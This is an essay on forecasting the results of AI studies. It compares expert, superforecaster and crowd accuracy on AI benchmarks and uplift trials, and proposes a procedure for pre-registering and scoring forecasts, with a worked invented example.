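In a group of 77, a success rate of 8.3% would mean about 6.4 successes instead of 5.1, or roughly one more. Even this may be too high, because people who needed AI to grow cells were probably less likely than the others to manage the rest. The trial recorded four successes with models, and a true rate of 8.3% would produce four or fewer about 22% of the time.

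The example also shows how large an effect the forecasters expected. Even if models had enabled everyone to grow cells, overall success would have risen only to 12%, far below the median forecast of 27%. To multiply overall success by 2.25, as the median forecasts implied, models would have had to raise the success rate at each of the three steps by about 31%. Models did help people get further, though most of the people who had them still didn't finish. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 stages of the work, and 21 of them were reached by a larger share of the group with models than of the group without.

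*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms to compare those that adopted AI coding tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. AI agents raised lines of code by 30% and the number of code changes submitted for review by 23%. But the number of work items that firms completed did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. The items didn't become longer either, judging by a statistical model of how long each would take.

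Code review limited the gains. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The comparison assumes that early and late adopters would have developed in the same way without agents. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because the time a firm needs for security checks and legal approval has little to do with its growth.

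*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found larger gains that shrank in the same way. The study followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Three generations of AI tools together increased saved code changes by 180%, but projects by only 50% and software releases by only 30%. These gains may be larger than those in the firms partly because the study measured individuals who had started using the tools, while the firms also employed people who had not.

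They explain the shrinkage with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage, *X*, with human effort, *H*. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one input does little to make up for a shortage of the other. If both inputs have equal weight, the output of the stage is

(½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Starting from *X* = *H* = 1, doubling *X* raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply of *X* raises it by only 26%. A forecaster who saw AI double the amount of code and expected twice as much finished software would be far too optimistic.

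If AI speeds up only part of a task, the overall gain may be almost nothing, but the task won't take longer. AI must also have added work, such as checking and correcting its code, to cause the slowdown in METR's first trial. The longer reviews in the firms show that AI can add work.

Both errors could arise if forecasters apply a single idea of how powerful AI is to every question. If AI is very good at some steps and of little use for others, their forecasts would be too low for benchmarks that test the first kind of step and too high for work that needs both. There is no direct evidence that forecasters think this way, but this explanation is simpler than two unrelated mistakes.

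### Exponential growth

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the common explanation that forecasts of capability run low because people tend to expect change to be linear, while AI's abilities grow exponentially. Epoch AI read the reasons that a few dozen participants in the AI Digest survey gave for their forecasts, and concluded that Cybench scores surprised them partly because they had not extended the existing trend.

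But LEAP's experts expected even slower progress than a straight line would give. Their median forecasts for FrontierMath imply a rise of 1.4 points a month until the end of 2025, 1.0 a month over the next two years, and less than 0.6 a month after that until the end of 2030. Continuing at 1.4 points a month would have given 65% by the end of 2027, instead of their forecast of 55%. The actual score had reached 94% by September 2026. Some slowing was a reasonable guess, because scores can't exceed 100% and the last problems may be the hardest, but the experts seem to have expected it too early.

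Forecasters also underestimated growth when they reasoned exponentially. The AI Digest survey asked participants to forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew by a factor of about 4.8.

Researchers dispute whether AI's growth is exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data on the length of tasks that AI can complete, and found that growth had already passed its fastest point. On a standard S-curve, that point is halfway to the ceiling, so at most one further doubling would remain. A few months later, METR's result for the Mythos model was about twice the previous best on its 80%-success measure, which is hard to reconcile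 with so low a ceiling. Ge and colleagues say they meant to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

Misjudging how fast AI capabilities grow can't explain why forecasts of uplift ran high. The experts were predicting the results of trials of existing tools, and anyone who underestimated growth would tend to expect too little uplift from later tools.

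### How firm the pattern is

Only two uplift trials have advance forecasts from outside experts, so the overestimates could be partly chance. Unbiased forecasters would overestimate both results one time in four. Sampling error could also explain much of the forecast error on the laboratory trial's ratio, and the programmers' trial may have been unusual.

The overestimates of uplift may also have little to do with AI. Forecasters have overestimated the effects of nudges, telephone campaigns and development programmes, and Hong and colleagues note that the forecasting error in their own trial fits this pattern. A general tendency to overrate interventions would explain the high uplift forecasts without any theory about benchmarks, but not the low capability forecasts, since a benchmark score isn't the effect of an intervention.

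Some forecasts of AI's practical importance, such as revenue forecasts, were too low. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were somewhat too high on most benchmarks and much too low on revenue, the reverse of the conventional wisdom. An outdated starting figure probably explains part of the revenue error. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of uplift, because it grows with the number of customers, and customers can pay for help they only believe they are getting. The developers in METR's first trial, for example, mistakenly thought AI had made them faster.

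Participants in the AI Digest survey also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025, and it did. A model can qualify for the high rating by giving people with basic training meaningful help in creating such a threat, so Epoch AI counts this forecast as an underestimate of uplift. However, the rating is OpenAI's judgement about risk rather than the result of a trial, and events with a 30% chance often happen.

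### Results that would separate the explanations

The most useful new evidence would come from asking the same people to forecast both a model's benchmark score and the result of an uplift trial of that model. So far, mostly different groups have made the two kinds of forecast. If the people who expect the highest scores also expect the most uplift, and the trial then finds little, that would suggest they treat scores as a guide to usefulness. Researchers could test this more directly by showing the model's actual score to a random half of the forecasters before they predict the trial result. If that half predicts more uplift than the other half and is less accurate, seeing the score misled them.

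A trial could test whether poor use of AI kept uplift below the forecasts by adding a group with much more training than the four hours given in the laboratory trial. If the trained group came close to the experts' forecasts, the experts had probably imagined skilled users. If training made little difference, the limits would be in the models or the work itself.

Forecasts for separate steps would test the bottleneck explanation. If it is right, people should be fairly accurate, or even too low, about how much code developers write with AI, but too high about how much software those developers release. If people tend to overrate interventions in general, both forecasts should be too high. Asking the same people to forecast comparable trials with and without AI, such as one of AI tutors and one of human tutors, would show whether they overrate AI in particular.

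If forecasters misread exponential growth as linear, their errors should be small over the first few months and grow quickly over longer periods, even on a log scale. Errors that are already large after three months would suggest another cause, such as an outdated starting score or an unexpected breakthrough.

More trials would show whether chance could explain the high forecasts of uplift. Unbiased forecasters would overestimate uplift in all of five independent trials only about 3% of the time. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a survey that asks the same people about benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion. Its questions cover 2026, which is about to end, so researchers should soon be able to check whether the same individuals underestimate capability and overestimate uplift. The survey can't replace forecasts of a randomized trial unless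 its uplift question can be answered without relying on people's impressions of their own speed.

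## Whether subject knowledge or forecasting skill makes the better forecaster

Many researchers who want forecasts of an AI study's results would ask specialists in the subject. Others would ask people with a record of accurate forecasts, even if they know little about the subject, because the Good Judgment Project, a study of forecasts about national security, found amateurs who predicted events at least as well as the experts did. A third approach is to average the answers of many people, without worrying much about who they are.

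### Rank, field and experience

The keyboard experiment allows the most detailed comparison because DellaVigna and Pope gave essentially the same survey to five groups. The table gives errors in points, and the rank correlations measure how closely the predicted order of the 15 treatments matches the actual order.

| Group | Error of one forecaster | Error of the group's average | Rank correlation, one forecaster | Rank correlation, group's average |
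|---|---|---|---|---|
| 208 academic experts | 169 | 94 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| 147 economics PhD students | 168 | 92 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| 158 undergraduates | 188 | 88 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| 160 business (MBA) students | 198 | 101 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| 762 online workers | 272 | 147 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

Among the academics, none of the usual signs of expertise was associated with better forecasts. Full professors' errors were 16 points larger than assistant professors', and associate professors' were 24 points larger, though both gaps could be due to chance after accounting for citations and field. Academics with more citations were no more accurate, and behavioural economists did no better than other economists or psychologists. Academics who had written a paper on the topic of a treatment, such as delayed payment, were no better at forecasting that treatment's result. Their errors were an estimated 7 points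 larger, and the confidence interval rules out an improvement of more than about 9 points.

Familiarity with the setting didn't improve forecasts. About half of the academics had used Amazon Mechanical Turk in their own research, and they forecast no better than the rest. DellaVigna and Pope also randomly assigned half of one group of online workers to do the keyboard task before forecasting, and the other half to do an unrelated task. The forecasts of those who had tried the keyboard task were off by 24 points more.

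PhD students were as accurate as the average expert on level and slightly more accurate on ranking. The academics had expected the students to be less accurate than the average expert and the 15 most-cited experts to be more accurate.

These comparisons may understate the value of subject knowledge, because everyone had seen three results from the same task and predicting the rest required no technical knowledge. DellaVigna and Pope suggest that experts could have an edge where institutional details matter, as in health insurance, or where they have time to deliberate. However, specialist knowledge was clearly relevant to Active Site's laboratory trial, where the virologists' forecasts of success rates were the least accurate.

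### One expert or twenty students

A typical expert forecast the keyboard results better than a typical undergraduate, but the undergraduates' average was better than the experts'. The undergraduates disagreed more with each other and had a smaller error in common. Since averaging cancels disagreement, the choice between the two groups depends on how many people a researcher can ask. For *n* randomly chosen forecasters, the expected squared error of their average is

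experts: 12,606 + 37,216/*n*

undergraduates: 9,769 + 50,502/*n*

Averaged forecasts from experts and undergraduates are equally accurate at just under five forecasters per group. One expert would have been a better choice than one undergraduate, but twenty undergraduates would have done better than twenty experts. The undergraduates' smaller shared error was estimated from only 15 treatments, so another experiment could easily reverse that difference. Online workers would never catch up with the experts at predicting the level of the results, however many took part, because averaging their forecasts would still leave a shared squared error of 23,660.

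### Confidence

DellaVigna and Vivalt report that academics on the Social Science Prediction Platform were "slightly" more accurate than non-academics, but that expertise in the study's field did not help. One possible reason is that forecasters benefit from knowing how experiments usually turn out, and that knowing the particular topic adds little to this.

More confident forecasters on the platform were less accurate. Vivalt (2025) notes that this differs from most earlier research and attributes it to overconfident individuals, whom the platform can track across studies.

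In the keyboard experiment, by contrast, more confident forecasters were more accurate, at least outside the academic group. DellaVigna and Pope asked forecasters how many of their 15 forecasts would be within 100 points of the result. Among online workers, average error was 5.4 points lower for each additional forecast they expected to get right. The difference was 3.8 points for students and 0.5 for academics, the last of which is indistinguishable from zero.

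The two findings may have the same cause. In the keyboard experiment, confident people gave higher forecasts, which helped because the less confident ones had guessed too low. Forecasts on the platform tend to be too high, so if confident people forecast higher there too, they would be further off. This is a guess that could be checked against the platform's data. In the keyboard experiment, confidence was also a weak predictor of who would rank the treatments well, so it is a poor basis for choosing forecasters.

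### How a record reveals skill

Past accuracy is a better guide to who will forecast well than subject knowledge. In the keyboard experiment, forecasters whose predictions were 100 points closer to the actual result for the treatment that paid 4 cents per 100 points were also closer on the other 14 treatments, by an average of 31 points for online workers, 24 for students and 10 for academics.

DellaVigna and Pope combined this measure with others, such as confidence and time spent on the survey, to pick the most promising fifth of each group. To avoid selecting people who had merely been lucky, they judged each person with a rule fitted to other people's data. Averaging the forecasts of 20 selected students gave an error of 76 points, compared with 81 for 20 selected online workers and 101 for 20 academics. Selecting academics in the same way did not improve accuracy.

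Some of this skill is specific to the task. Anyone who knows roughly how many points people typically score would be fairly accurate on every treatment, and accuracy on the 4-cent bonus was a weaker guide to how well someone ranked the treatments. Accuracy across unrelated studies is better evidence of general skill, and DellaVigna and Vivalt found that forecasters' accuracy in one study correlated substantially with their accuracy in others.

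Even so, it takes several studies to tell skill from luck. Suppose that researchers score each forecaster relative to others who forecast the same study, and that a person's scores on any two studies have a correlation of *r*. After *k* studies, the share of the variation in average scores that reflects lasting differences between people is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If *r* were 0.1, that share would be 10% after one study, 36% after five and 69% after twenty. The Social Science Prediction Platform ranks people by absolute error only if they have made at least ten forecasts across at least five studies. With *r* at 0.1, luck would still account for most of the differences between people who had just met that minimum.

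The platform also pays a panel to forecast regularly. According to its newsletters, the original members were more than 90 academic researchers. The panel was more accurate than other users, but people outside it who forecast repeatedly did not all share this advantage, so practice alone probably doesn't explain it. Pay may not explain it either. When DellaVigna and Pope promised about 250 online workers up to $5 each for accuracy, instead of a small chance of a larger prize, the workers' forecasts did not improve. The panel's members may be more skilled or more interested in the work.

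### Superforecasters and experts on AI

People with good forecasting records have had less success than domain experts at predicting AI capability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the four AI results that occurred, while domain experts gave 24.6%.

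If the four results were independent, the probability of all four occurring was about 65 times as high under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If a single burst of progress produced all four, the ratio could be as low as about 4.

Across all 38 resolved questions in the tournament, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 SD, which could be due to chance. Both superforecasters and experts were much more accurate than members of the public, who scored 1.82 SD below the median participant.

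The LEAP panel shows a similar but weaker pattern. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), superforecasters and experts differed on few questions, and where they did, the experts tended to expect more progress. Forecasts did not differ systematically between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. If technical knowledge of AI were the main reason for the experts' higher forecasts, the computer scientists should have forecast more progress than the other experts, although the economists on such a panel may also know a good deal about AI.

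Todd judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress the most. For instance, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd bases this ranking on a selection of forecasts rather than a formal score for each group.

By spring 2026, the superforecasters' predictions had largely caught up with the experts'. Their median forecast for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of the year was 3.5 hours, compared with the experts' 3.4, and they expected it to reach eight hours two years sooner than the experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the same people twice, nine months apart, how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86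 to 8.06, which halved the gap, while the public's average barely changed.

Individual forecasts varied widely around these averages and medians. In late 2025, the median expert expected a score of 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) by the end of 2030, while the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60%. A researcher who asked only one superforecaster could therefore have received a much higher forecast than a typical expert's.

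### What averaging leaves behind

In the 2022 tournament, taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about 1 SD over individual forecasts, more than five times the largest gap in accuracy between groups. There was weak evidence that these medians beat a forecast of no change, but they did not beat one that extended the current trend.

Averaging still leaves the error that forecasters share. Suppose three people forecast 10, 20 and 30, and the truth is 5. Their squared errors are 25, 225 and 625, which average 291.7. The forecasts average 20, and their squared distances from 20 average 66.7. Subtracting this spread gives the squared error of the average forecast:

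291.7 − 66.7 = 225

All three forecasts were too high, by 15 on average, and the remaining 225 is 15 squared. If the truth had been 20, the average would have been right. The average can also be less accurate than the best individual forecast, as it was here, where the person who said 10 was much closer.

*On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) compares an average of forecasts to a portfolio of investments. Adding forecasters reduces the risk of error, as adding different shares reduces the risk of loss, but the risk that the forecasters or shares have in common remains.

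Averaging can help much less than it did in the keyboard experiment. In the contests that *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) analyses, the combined forecast missed by 20% on average, compared with about 22% for a randomly chosen participant. The paper suggests that crowds have a reputation for accuracy because people mostly notice the cases where the crowd did well. The contests' winners missed by only 15%, but nobody could have known beforehand who would win, and some winners were probably lucky.

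Agreement between forecasters does not show that their shared error is small. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) examined expert judgements with known outcomes and found that agreement did not predict how well a panel performed. Before the result arrives, a researcher can see how much the forecasts differ, but not how far off they all are. For example, nearly all the experts who forecast METR's first trial expected a speedup, but the tasks took longer.

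A few extreme forecasts can also make a mean forecast less accurate. For seven of the 15 keyboard treatments, more than half of the academics came closer to the result than their mean forecast did. In six of those cases the mean was too low, probably because a minority of very low forecasts pulled it down. More than half of a group can't come closer than its median forecast, because if the median is too low, everyone who forecast less is further off, and likewise for higher forecasts if it is too high.

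Combining forecasts from different groups helps most when some are too high and others too low. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and domain experts expected $3.50. Both were too low, as the actual cost was $7.50. Averaging the two medians gives $4.00, which is worse than the superforecasters' forecast and only slightly better than choosing a group at random. Adding forecasts from AI systems, which now roughly match superforecasters on ordinary event questions, would have the same limitation if they erred in the same direction.

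### Skill or caution

A simple rule of expecting less change than specialists do could explain much of the superforecasters' record. They forecast less change than the experts did for hydrogen costs, carbon capture, all four AI results and how well novices with AI would do in the laboratory. They were more accurate than the experts on the climate technologies and the laboratory trial, where less happened than either group expected, and less accurate on AI capability, where more happened. Lowering the experts' forecasts of change without thinking about the questions would have produced a similar pattern of successes and failures.

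The same doubt applies to good forecasting records in social science. Most effects are smaller than forecasters expect, so someone who predicts a small effect every time will look skilled across many unrelated studies. That habit would help in forecasting the next nudge trial but hurt in forecasting a study where AI has an unusually large effect.

The superforecasters' latest forecasts for the length of tasks AI can complete are higher than the experts', so caution can't fully explain how the two groups differ. The superforecasters may rely on history rather than simply expect little change. They expected people with up to a year's experience to make up 10% of new hires at large technology companies by the end of 2040, while the experts expected 7.8%. The share is now about 7%, so the superforecasters expected the larger change, but back towards its 2019 and 2023 level of 15%. Relying on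 history works well for predicting the effects of nudges, which have usually been small, but badly when AI progress speeds up. However, the hiring forecast is only one question, and the superforecasters may just have doubted that AI would replace junior staff.

The clearest test would be to have superforecasters and specialists rank several AI treatments by effect size, because reducing every predicted effect by the same proportion doesn't change the order. If the superforecasters' ranking were more accurate, caution could not be the reason. The two uplift trials with outside forecasts each had only one AI treatment, so neither allows this test.

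Level accuracy could also help separate the two explanations if the same people forecast many uplift trials and capability measurements. Researchers could shrink the specialists' forecasts by a factor estimated from earlier studies, then compare them with the superforecasters' unadjusted forecasts on new studies. If the shrunken forecasts were just as accurate, the superforecasters would have added little beyond caution. The studies should include some with unexpectedly large effects, since caution and skill can produce similar forecasts when every effect is small.

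## How to attach pre-registered forecasts to an AI study

Active Site contacted the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025, while the laboratory trial with biology novices was still running, so Parry and colleagues had time to collect forecasts from 77 people before anyone knew the result. Few other teams running AI trials seem to have asked for forecasts. Social scientists have a routine for collecting them, and most of it would also work for AI studies.

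### How the Social Science Prediction Platform works

Researchers can post a survey on the Social Science Prediction Platform for free. They mark one or more key questions, and for each one they state the unit and whether the question concerns an average or an effect. The platform's *Forecasting Survey Guide* recommends surveys that take 10 to 15 minutes, with a one- or two-page description of the participants, sample size, randomization, treatments and timing. Once the platform's staff approve the survey, researchers can open it to everyone or only to people they invite. After the study, the platform asks them to report the result.

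The platform time-stamps forecasts both when people make them and when the researchers receive them, as Hoeberling explains in *Emerging benefits and insights from a year of forecasting*. A team can postpone delivery until its trial is over and then prove that the forecasts did not influence how it ran the study. According to the platform's *FAQ*, its founders chose surveys over a prediction market because traders see each other's guesses before making their own.

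Surveys typically get about 50 responses, which the platform's *Newsletters* credit to a paid panel. According to *About the Forecasting Panel*, members must complete at least 80% of the surveys posted in each half-year, or roughly 15 to 25. They earn $200 per half-year, and after a full year the more accurate half get another $300. The platform has already collected forecasts for at least one AI product, a mental health app in Mexico.

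Some researchers also pay for accuracy. Franzoni and Stanaj (2026), in *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes*, collected forecasts in February for a trial due to run until mid-March, and offered a fixed payment for any forecast within set bounds of the result. Barker, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Training Survey*, used the same rule with a 5% lottery. The rule is simple, but it rewards people for naming the most likely result instead of the average they expect. Someone who sees a 60% chance that an AI tool saves no time and a 40% chance that it saves 40% has the best chance of being paid if they answer zero, although the average they expect is 16%.

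### How the survey format affects forecasts

Before the platform opened, DellaVigna and colleagues tested whether the format of a survey changes the answers. They randomly varied four features in surveys about three development trials.

| Feature | Average forecast with one version | Average forecast with the other | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect used in an example | 0.1 SD: 0.16 | 0.3 SD: 0.17 | 0.53 |
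| Unit of the answer | Original units: 0.16 | SD: 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Way of answering | Typed number: 0.16 | Slider: 0.17 | 0.93 |
| Range of the slider | ±0.5 SD: 0.12 | ±1 SD: 0.21 | below 0.01 |

Only the slider's range made a clear difference. Just one person who used the narrow slider chose its maximum of 0.5 SD, so it did not simply cut off high answers. Forecasters may have taken the range as a hint about which effects were plausible. The other three features could still matter a little. For the choice of unit, the standard errors do not rule out a difference of about 0.05 SD, nearly a third of the average forecast.

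Typed numbers avoid the slider problem, and the Social Science Prediction Platform's guide warns that sliders are hard to use on phones. But typed answers varied more (an SD of 0.25, compared with 0.16 for sliders), and a single typing error can distort an average. The platform suggests limiting the answers people can enter or using the median.

DellaVigna and colleagues conclude that 15 to 30 forecasters should be enough for similar projects. With 20 people, the average forecast for one of their outcomes would have had a standard error of about 0.04 SD. A small standard error means that the survey measures forecasters' average view precisely, but that view can still be far from the true result.

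Studies of accuracy also suggest that small groups are enough. *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds* reports that individual experts picked the better of two policies 65% of the time. Averaging ten experts' forecasts raised this by 18 percentage points, and averaging 30 raised it only about three points more, to 86%. For forecasts of inflation and economic growth, Diebold and colleagues found that most of the gain from averaging comes from the first five to ten people.

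Comparing kinds of forecasters requires more people. If individual forecasts have an SD of 0.18, as they did for the outcome above, the difference between the averages of two groups of 20 has a standard error of about 0.06, so only a gap of more than about 0.11 SD would be distinguishable from chance.

### A procedure for AI studies

There appears to be no standard procedure for attaching forecasts to AI trials. The table separates practices that social scientists and forecasting researchers already use from those that are only proposed.

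| Step | Existing practice | Proposal for AI studies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the quantity | Researchers choose key questions when they post the survey | Always include the study's registered main outcome, and say what would make a question void |
| 2. Ask about each arm | Some surveys ask for averages and others for effects | Ask for both |
| 3. Describe the study | One or two pages, often with a link to the full plan | Add the model's version and settings, what the control arm may use, and participants' experience with AI |
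| 4. Recruit forecasters | A standing panel and invited experts | At least 15 people from each of two or more groups, such as subject specialists and superforecasters |
| 5. Collect a range | Often a single number and a question about confidence | The 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles |
| 6. Time-stamp the forecasts | Collect them before the results are known | Close the survey before anyone can compare the arms, and withhold the forecasts from the research team until the trial ends |
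| 7. Score them | Compare the average forecast with the result | Register the scoring rule and the baseline forecasts along with the questions |
| 8. Publish | Report the results of key questions | Publish all forecasts by a fixed date, even if the trial fails |

A quantile is a value that the result has a stated chance of falling below. Someone whose 10% quantile is 5 thinks the result has a 10% chance of being lower than 5.

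The second step matters because researchers can't recover these forecasts later. McKenzie and Miguel acknowledge that the team studying irregular migration from The Gambia did not think to ask beforehand how many people in the control group would migrate.

Researchers can collect forecasts at any time before they know the results, even after the last participant has finished. For AI trials, it is probably best to wait until recruitment ends, because the description given to forecasters can then state which AI model the participants can use and how much experience they have with AI. Researchers should fix the questions earlier, because a team that has glimpsed its data could choose to ask about the outcomes with the oddest results.

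### An invented trial

Suppose an insurer randomly assigns 160 claims handlers to work with or without an AI agent for six weeks. The main outcome is the average time per claim, and the researchers expect a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The main question could be:

> By what percentage will the average time per claim be lower among staff assigned to have the agent than among staff assigned to work without it, according to the main analysis in the registered plan? Enter a negative number for an increase. Give the values that the study's estimate has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of falling below.

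"Assigned to have" means that staff who never open the agent still count. Forecasters are also predicting the trial's estimate rather than the true effect, so they should allow for sampling error. If a forecaster's uncertainty about the true effect has an SD of 5 points and the trial's standard error is 4, the forecast range should reflect an SD of about 6.4 (the square root of 5² + 4²). Vivalt told AI models to include both kinds of uncertainty, and human forecasters probably need the same instruction.

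Two more questions are about the average number of minutes per claim in each arm. Ana expects 60 minutes without the agent and 48 with it, a saving of 20%. Ben expects 50 and 39, a saving of 22%. The averages in the trial are 50 and 44, a saving of 12%.

Ana predicted a saving of 12 minutes per claim, twice the actual 6. If she had known that the control arm would take 50 minutes, her predicted saving of 20% would have been 10 minutes. About 2 minutes of her error came from misjudging the control arm and 4 from overestimating the agent. Ben was right about the control arm, so his whole error of 5 minutes came from overestimating the agent.

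### The quantile score

To score a quantile, let *q* be its probability, *f* the forecaster's value and *r* the result. The quantile score is

2*q*(*r* − *f*) if the result is at or above the forecast

2(1 − *q*)(*f* − *r*) if the result is below the forecast

Lower scores are better. For the median, *q* is 0.5 and the score is the absolute error. For the 10% quantile, the score rises by 1.8 for each point the result falls below the forecast and by 0.2 for each point above it.

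These unequal penalties give forecasters a reason to be honest. If a forecaster raises their 10% quantile slightly, they lose 1.8 per point when the result is below it and gain 0.2 per point when the result is above it. The expected loss and gain are equal when the forecaster believes the result has a 10% chance of falling below the quantile, because 0.1 × 1.8 equals 0.9 × 0.2. Forecasters expect a worse score if they report any other value, which isn't true when they are scored on interval coverage.

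Ana's quantiles are 17, 20 and 23. With a result of 12, her scores are 1.8 × 5 = 9.0, 8.0 and 0.2 × 11 = 2.2, for an average of 6.4. Ben's quantiles are 5, 22 and 38, and his scores are 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, 10.0 and 0.2 × 26 = 5.2, for an average of 5.5. Ana's median was closer to the result, but Ben did better because Ana was much too sure of herself.

| Forecast of time saved (%) | 10% | 50% | 90% | Average score |
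|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 17 | 20 | 23 | 6.4 |
| Ben | 5 | 22 | 38 | 5.5 |
| Average of Ana and Ben | 11 | 21 | 30.5 | 4.3 |
| No effect, as a single number | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.0 |
| No effect, with a range | −14 | 0 | 14 | 5.9 |
| Last comparable trial | −9 | 6 | 21 | 4.0 |
| AI model | 4 | 17 | 31 | 3.5 |

Averaging Ana's and Ben's quantiles gives a better score than either of them got.

Ana and Ben's ranking depends on luck. If chance had raised the result by one standard error, to 16%, Ana would have scored 2.4 and Ben 4.2. Researchers should therefore publish the standard error next to the scores and avoid naming a best forecaster after one trial.

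Percentage points are a reasonable scale for modest effects like these. If AI might halve the time or double it, researchers should score forecasts on the logarithm of the ratio of the two arms' times. Quantiles make this easy, because the logarithm of a forecaster's 10% quantile for the ratio is also their 10% quantile for the logarithm of the ratio.

### Baseline forecasts

A forecast of exactly zero is too easy a baseline, because it has no range and the quantile score penalizes false certainty. Ana and Ben both beat its score of 12 (lower is better), but Ana does not beat the 5.9 scored by a forecast with a sensible range around zero.

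The range has to come from a formula that the researchers register in advance. In this example, the last comparable trial found a saving of 6% with a standard error of 5 points. The new trial has an expected standard error of 4, and the researchers assume that true effects typically differ by 10 points between such trials. The 10% and 90% quantiles are then

6 ± 1.28 × √(5² + 4² + 10²) ≈ 6 ± 15

For the forecast of no effect, the centre is zero, so the 5² disappears. The scores depend heavily on the assumed 10 points. If the researchers had assumed 20, the last trial would have scored 5.6 instead of 4.0, and Ben would have narrowly beaten it. A team that set this number after seeing the result could use it to decide whether its forecasters looked skilled.

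The team should also name in advance the comparable trial it will use as a baseline, because the choice can greatly change the baseline. For a new biology trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* would suggest a large gain, while Active Site's laboratory trial would suggest almost none.

For the AI baseline, a team can follow Vivalt's method and give a model the study description and the questions, without web access. The team should register the prompt, the model's version and its reasoning setting. Longer descriptions tended to go with better forecasts, which is a reason to give the model the whole plan. But human forecasters usually read only a page or two, so the model could score better because it had more information. Running the model once with the short description and once with the full plan would show how much the extra detail helps.

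Recording a forecast while the trial is running also keeps the results from influencing it, as long as nobody has released any. The team could therefore add a third run in which the model searches the web for similar trials, as a human expert might.

### Models, control arms and users that change

Standard trial methods assume that the treatment stays the same and that the control group goes without it. In interviews that Paskov and colleagues conducted in July and August 2025, researchers described how AI trials make both assumptions hard to meet. The interviews aren't enough to estimate how often this happens, because only 16 of the 53 people contacted took part and nearly all of them worked in the United States. But a forecaster could be right about the AI and still be wrong about the result if the treatment changed or the control group used it.

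AI companies sometimes update a model without telling researchers. One interviewee, who was planning a cybersecurity experiment, noticed that the model had begun to refuse more requests and that the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches all participants at once, the comparison between arms can remain fair, but the trial measures the effect of a model that changed during the study.

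The best protection against the model changing during the trial is an agreement with the company to keep one version available throughout. Without one, researchers should name the starting version in the question and state that forecasts stand if the company makes minor updates. The question could become void if the researchers switch to a different model before, say, three quarters of the work is done. This condition should depend only on which model participants had, because voiding a question when the AI performs unexpectedly would defeat the purpose of forecasting.

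It is hard to keep people in a control arm from using AI. An interviewee contrasted this with drug trials, where people who don't receive the drug probably can't get it elsewhere. Suppose AI cuts the time per claim by 20%, and a quarter of the control arm secretly uses an equally good model. The control arm's average time then falls by 5%, so the measured saving is only about 16% (15/95). Someone who correctly forecast 20% would appear too optimistic.

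The researchers should explain in the description how they will keep AI out of the control arm, such as by blocking websites or handing out restricted laptops. In a separate question, they can ask forecasters what share of the control arm will use AI anyway. They can estimate the true share from computer logs and an amnesty after the trial, in which participants can admit to using AI without penalty. Paying participants for good results makes the work more realistic, but it also gives the control arm a reason to cheat.

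Users' skill can change during a trial. One interviewee expected a complete novice to gain little from AI at first, but thought they might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Forecasters therefore need to know how many participants have used similar tools, how much training they will get and how long the trial lasts. In the insurer's trial, the survey could ask for separate forecasts for the first two weeks and the last two. A forecaster who correctly predicted a large gain by the end but misjudged how quickly staff would learn would then get credit for the later forecast.

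Researchers also can't hide from participants whether they have AI, and participants' expectations may affect how hard they work. The forecast question should therefore state that the measured effect includes this influence. Since many developers in METR's follow-up avoided working without AI, researchers should also ask forecasters how many participants will drop out of each arm.

### Trials of dangerous capabilities

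People forecasting the results of a biological or cybersecurity trial may need details that could help an attacker. For this reason, the Forecasting Research Institute asked some questions about pathogens in a separate survey instead of its main 2022 tournament. Paskov and colleagues describe a similar approach to reporting, with a public summary and more detail for approved readers.

A team could write a public description that leaves out the methods but still gives the number of steps, the time allowed, the help available to the control arm and the pass mark. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that AI companies' reports often omit even whether participants had a day or a week. Specialists cleared to see the full protocol could forecast from it. To find out whether the hidden details improve forecasts, the team could give a random half of these specialists only the public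 description.

Three of the 16 studies that the interviewees discussed will probably never be published, because of security or commercial secrecy. The team behind such a study could still give its forecasts a public time stamp. It would put the forecasts and a long random string in a file, then publish the file's cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. An outside auditor who later receives the file can recompute the hash to check that nobody has changed the file. The random string stops people from working out the forecasts by trying likely numbers. The team could still withhold an embarrassing file, so the auditor should know from the start that the file exists and when to expect it.

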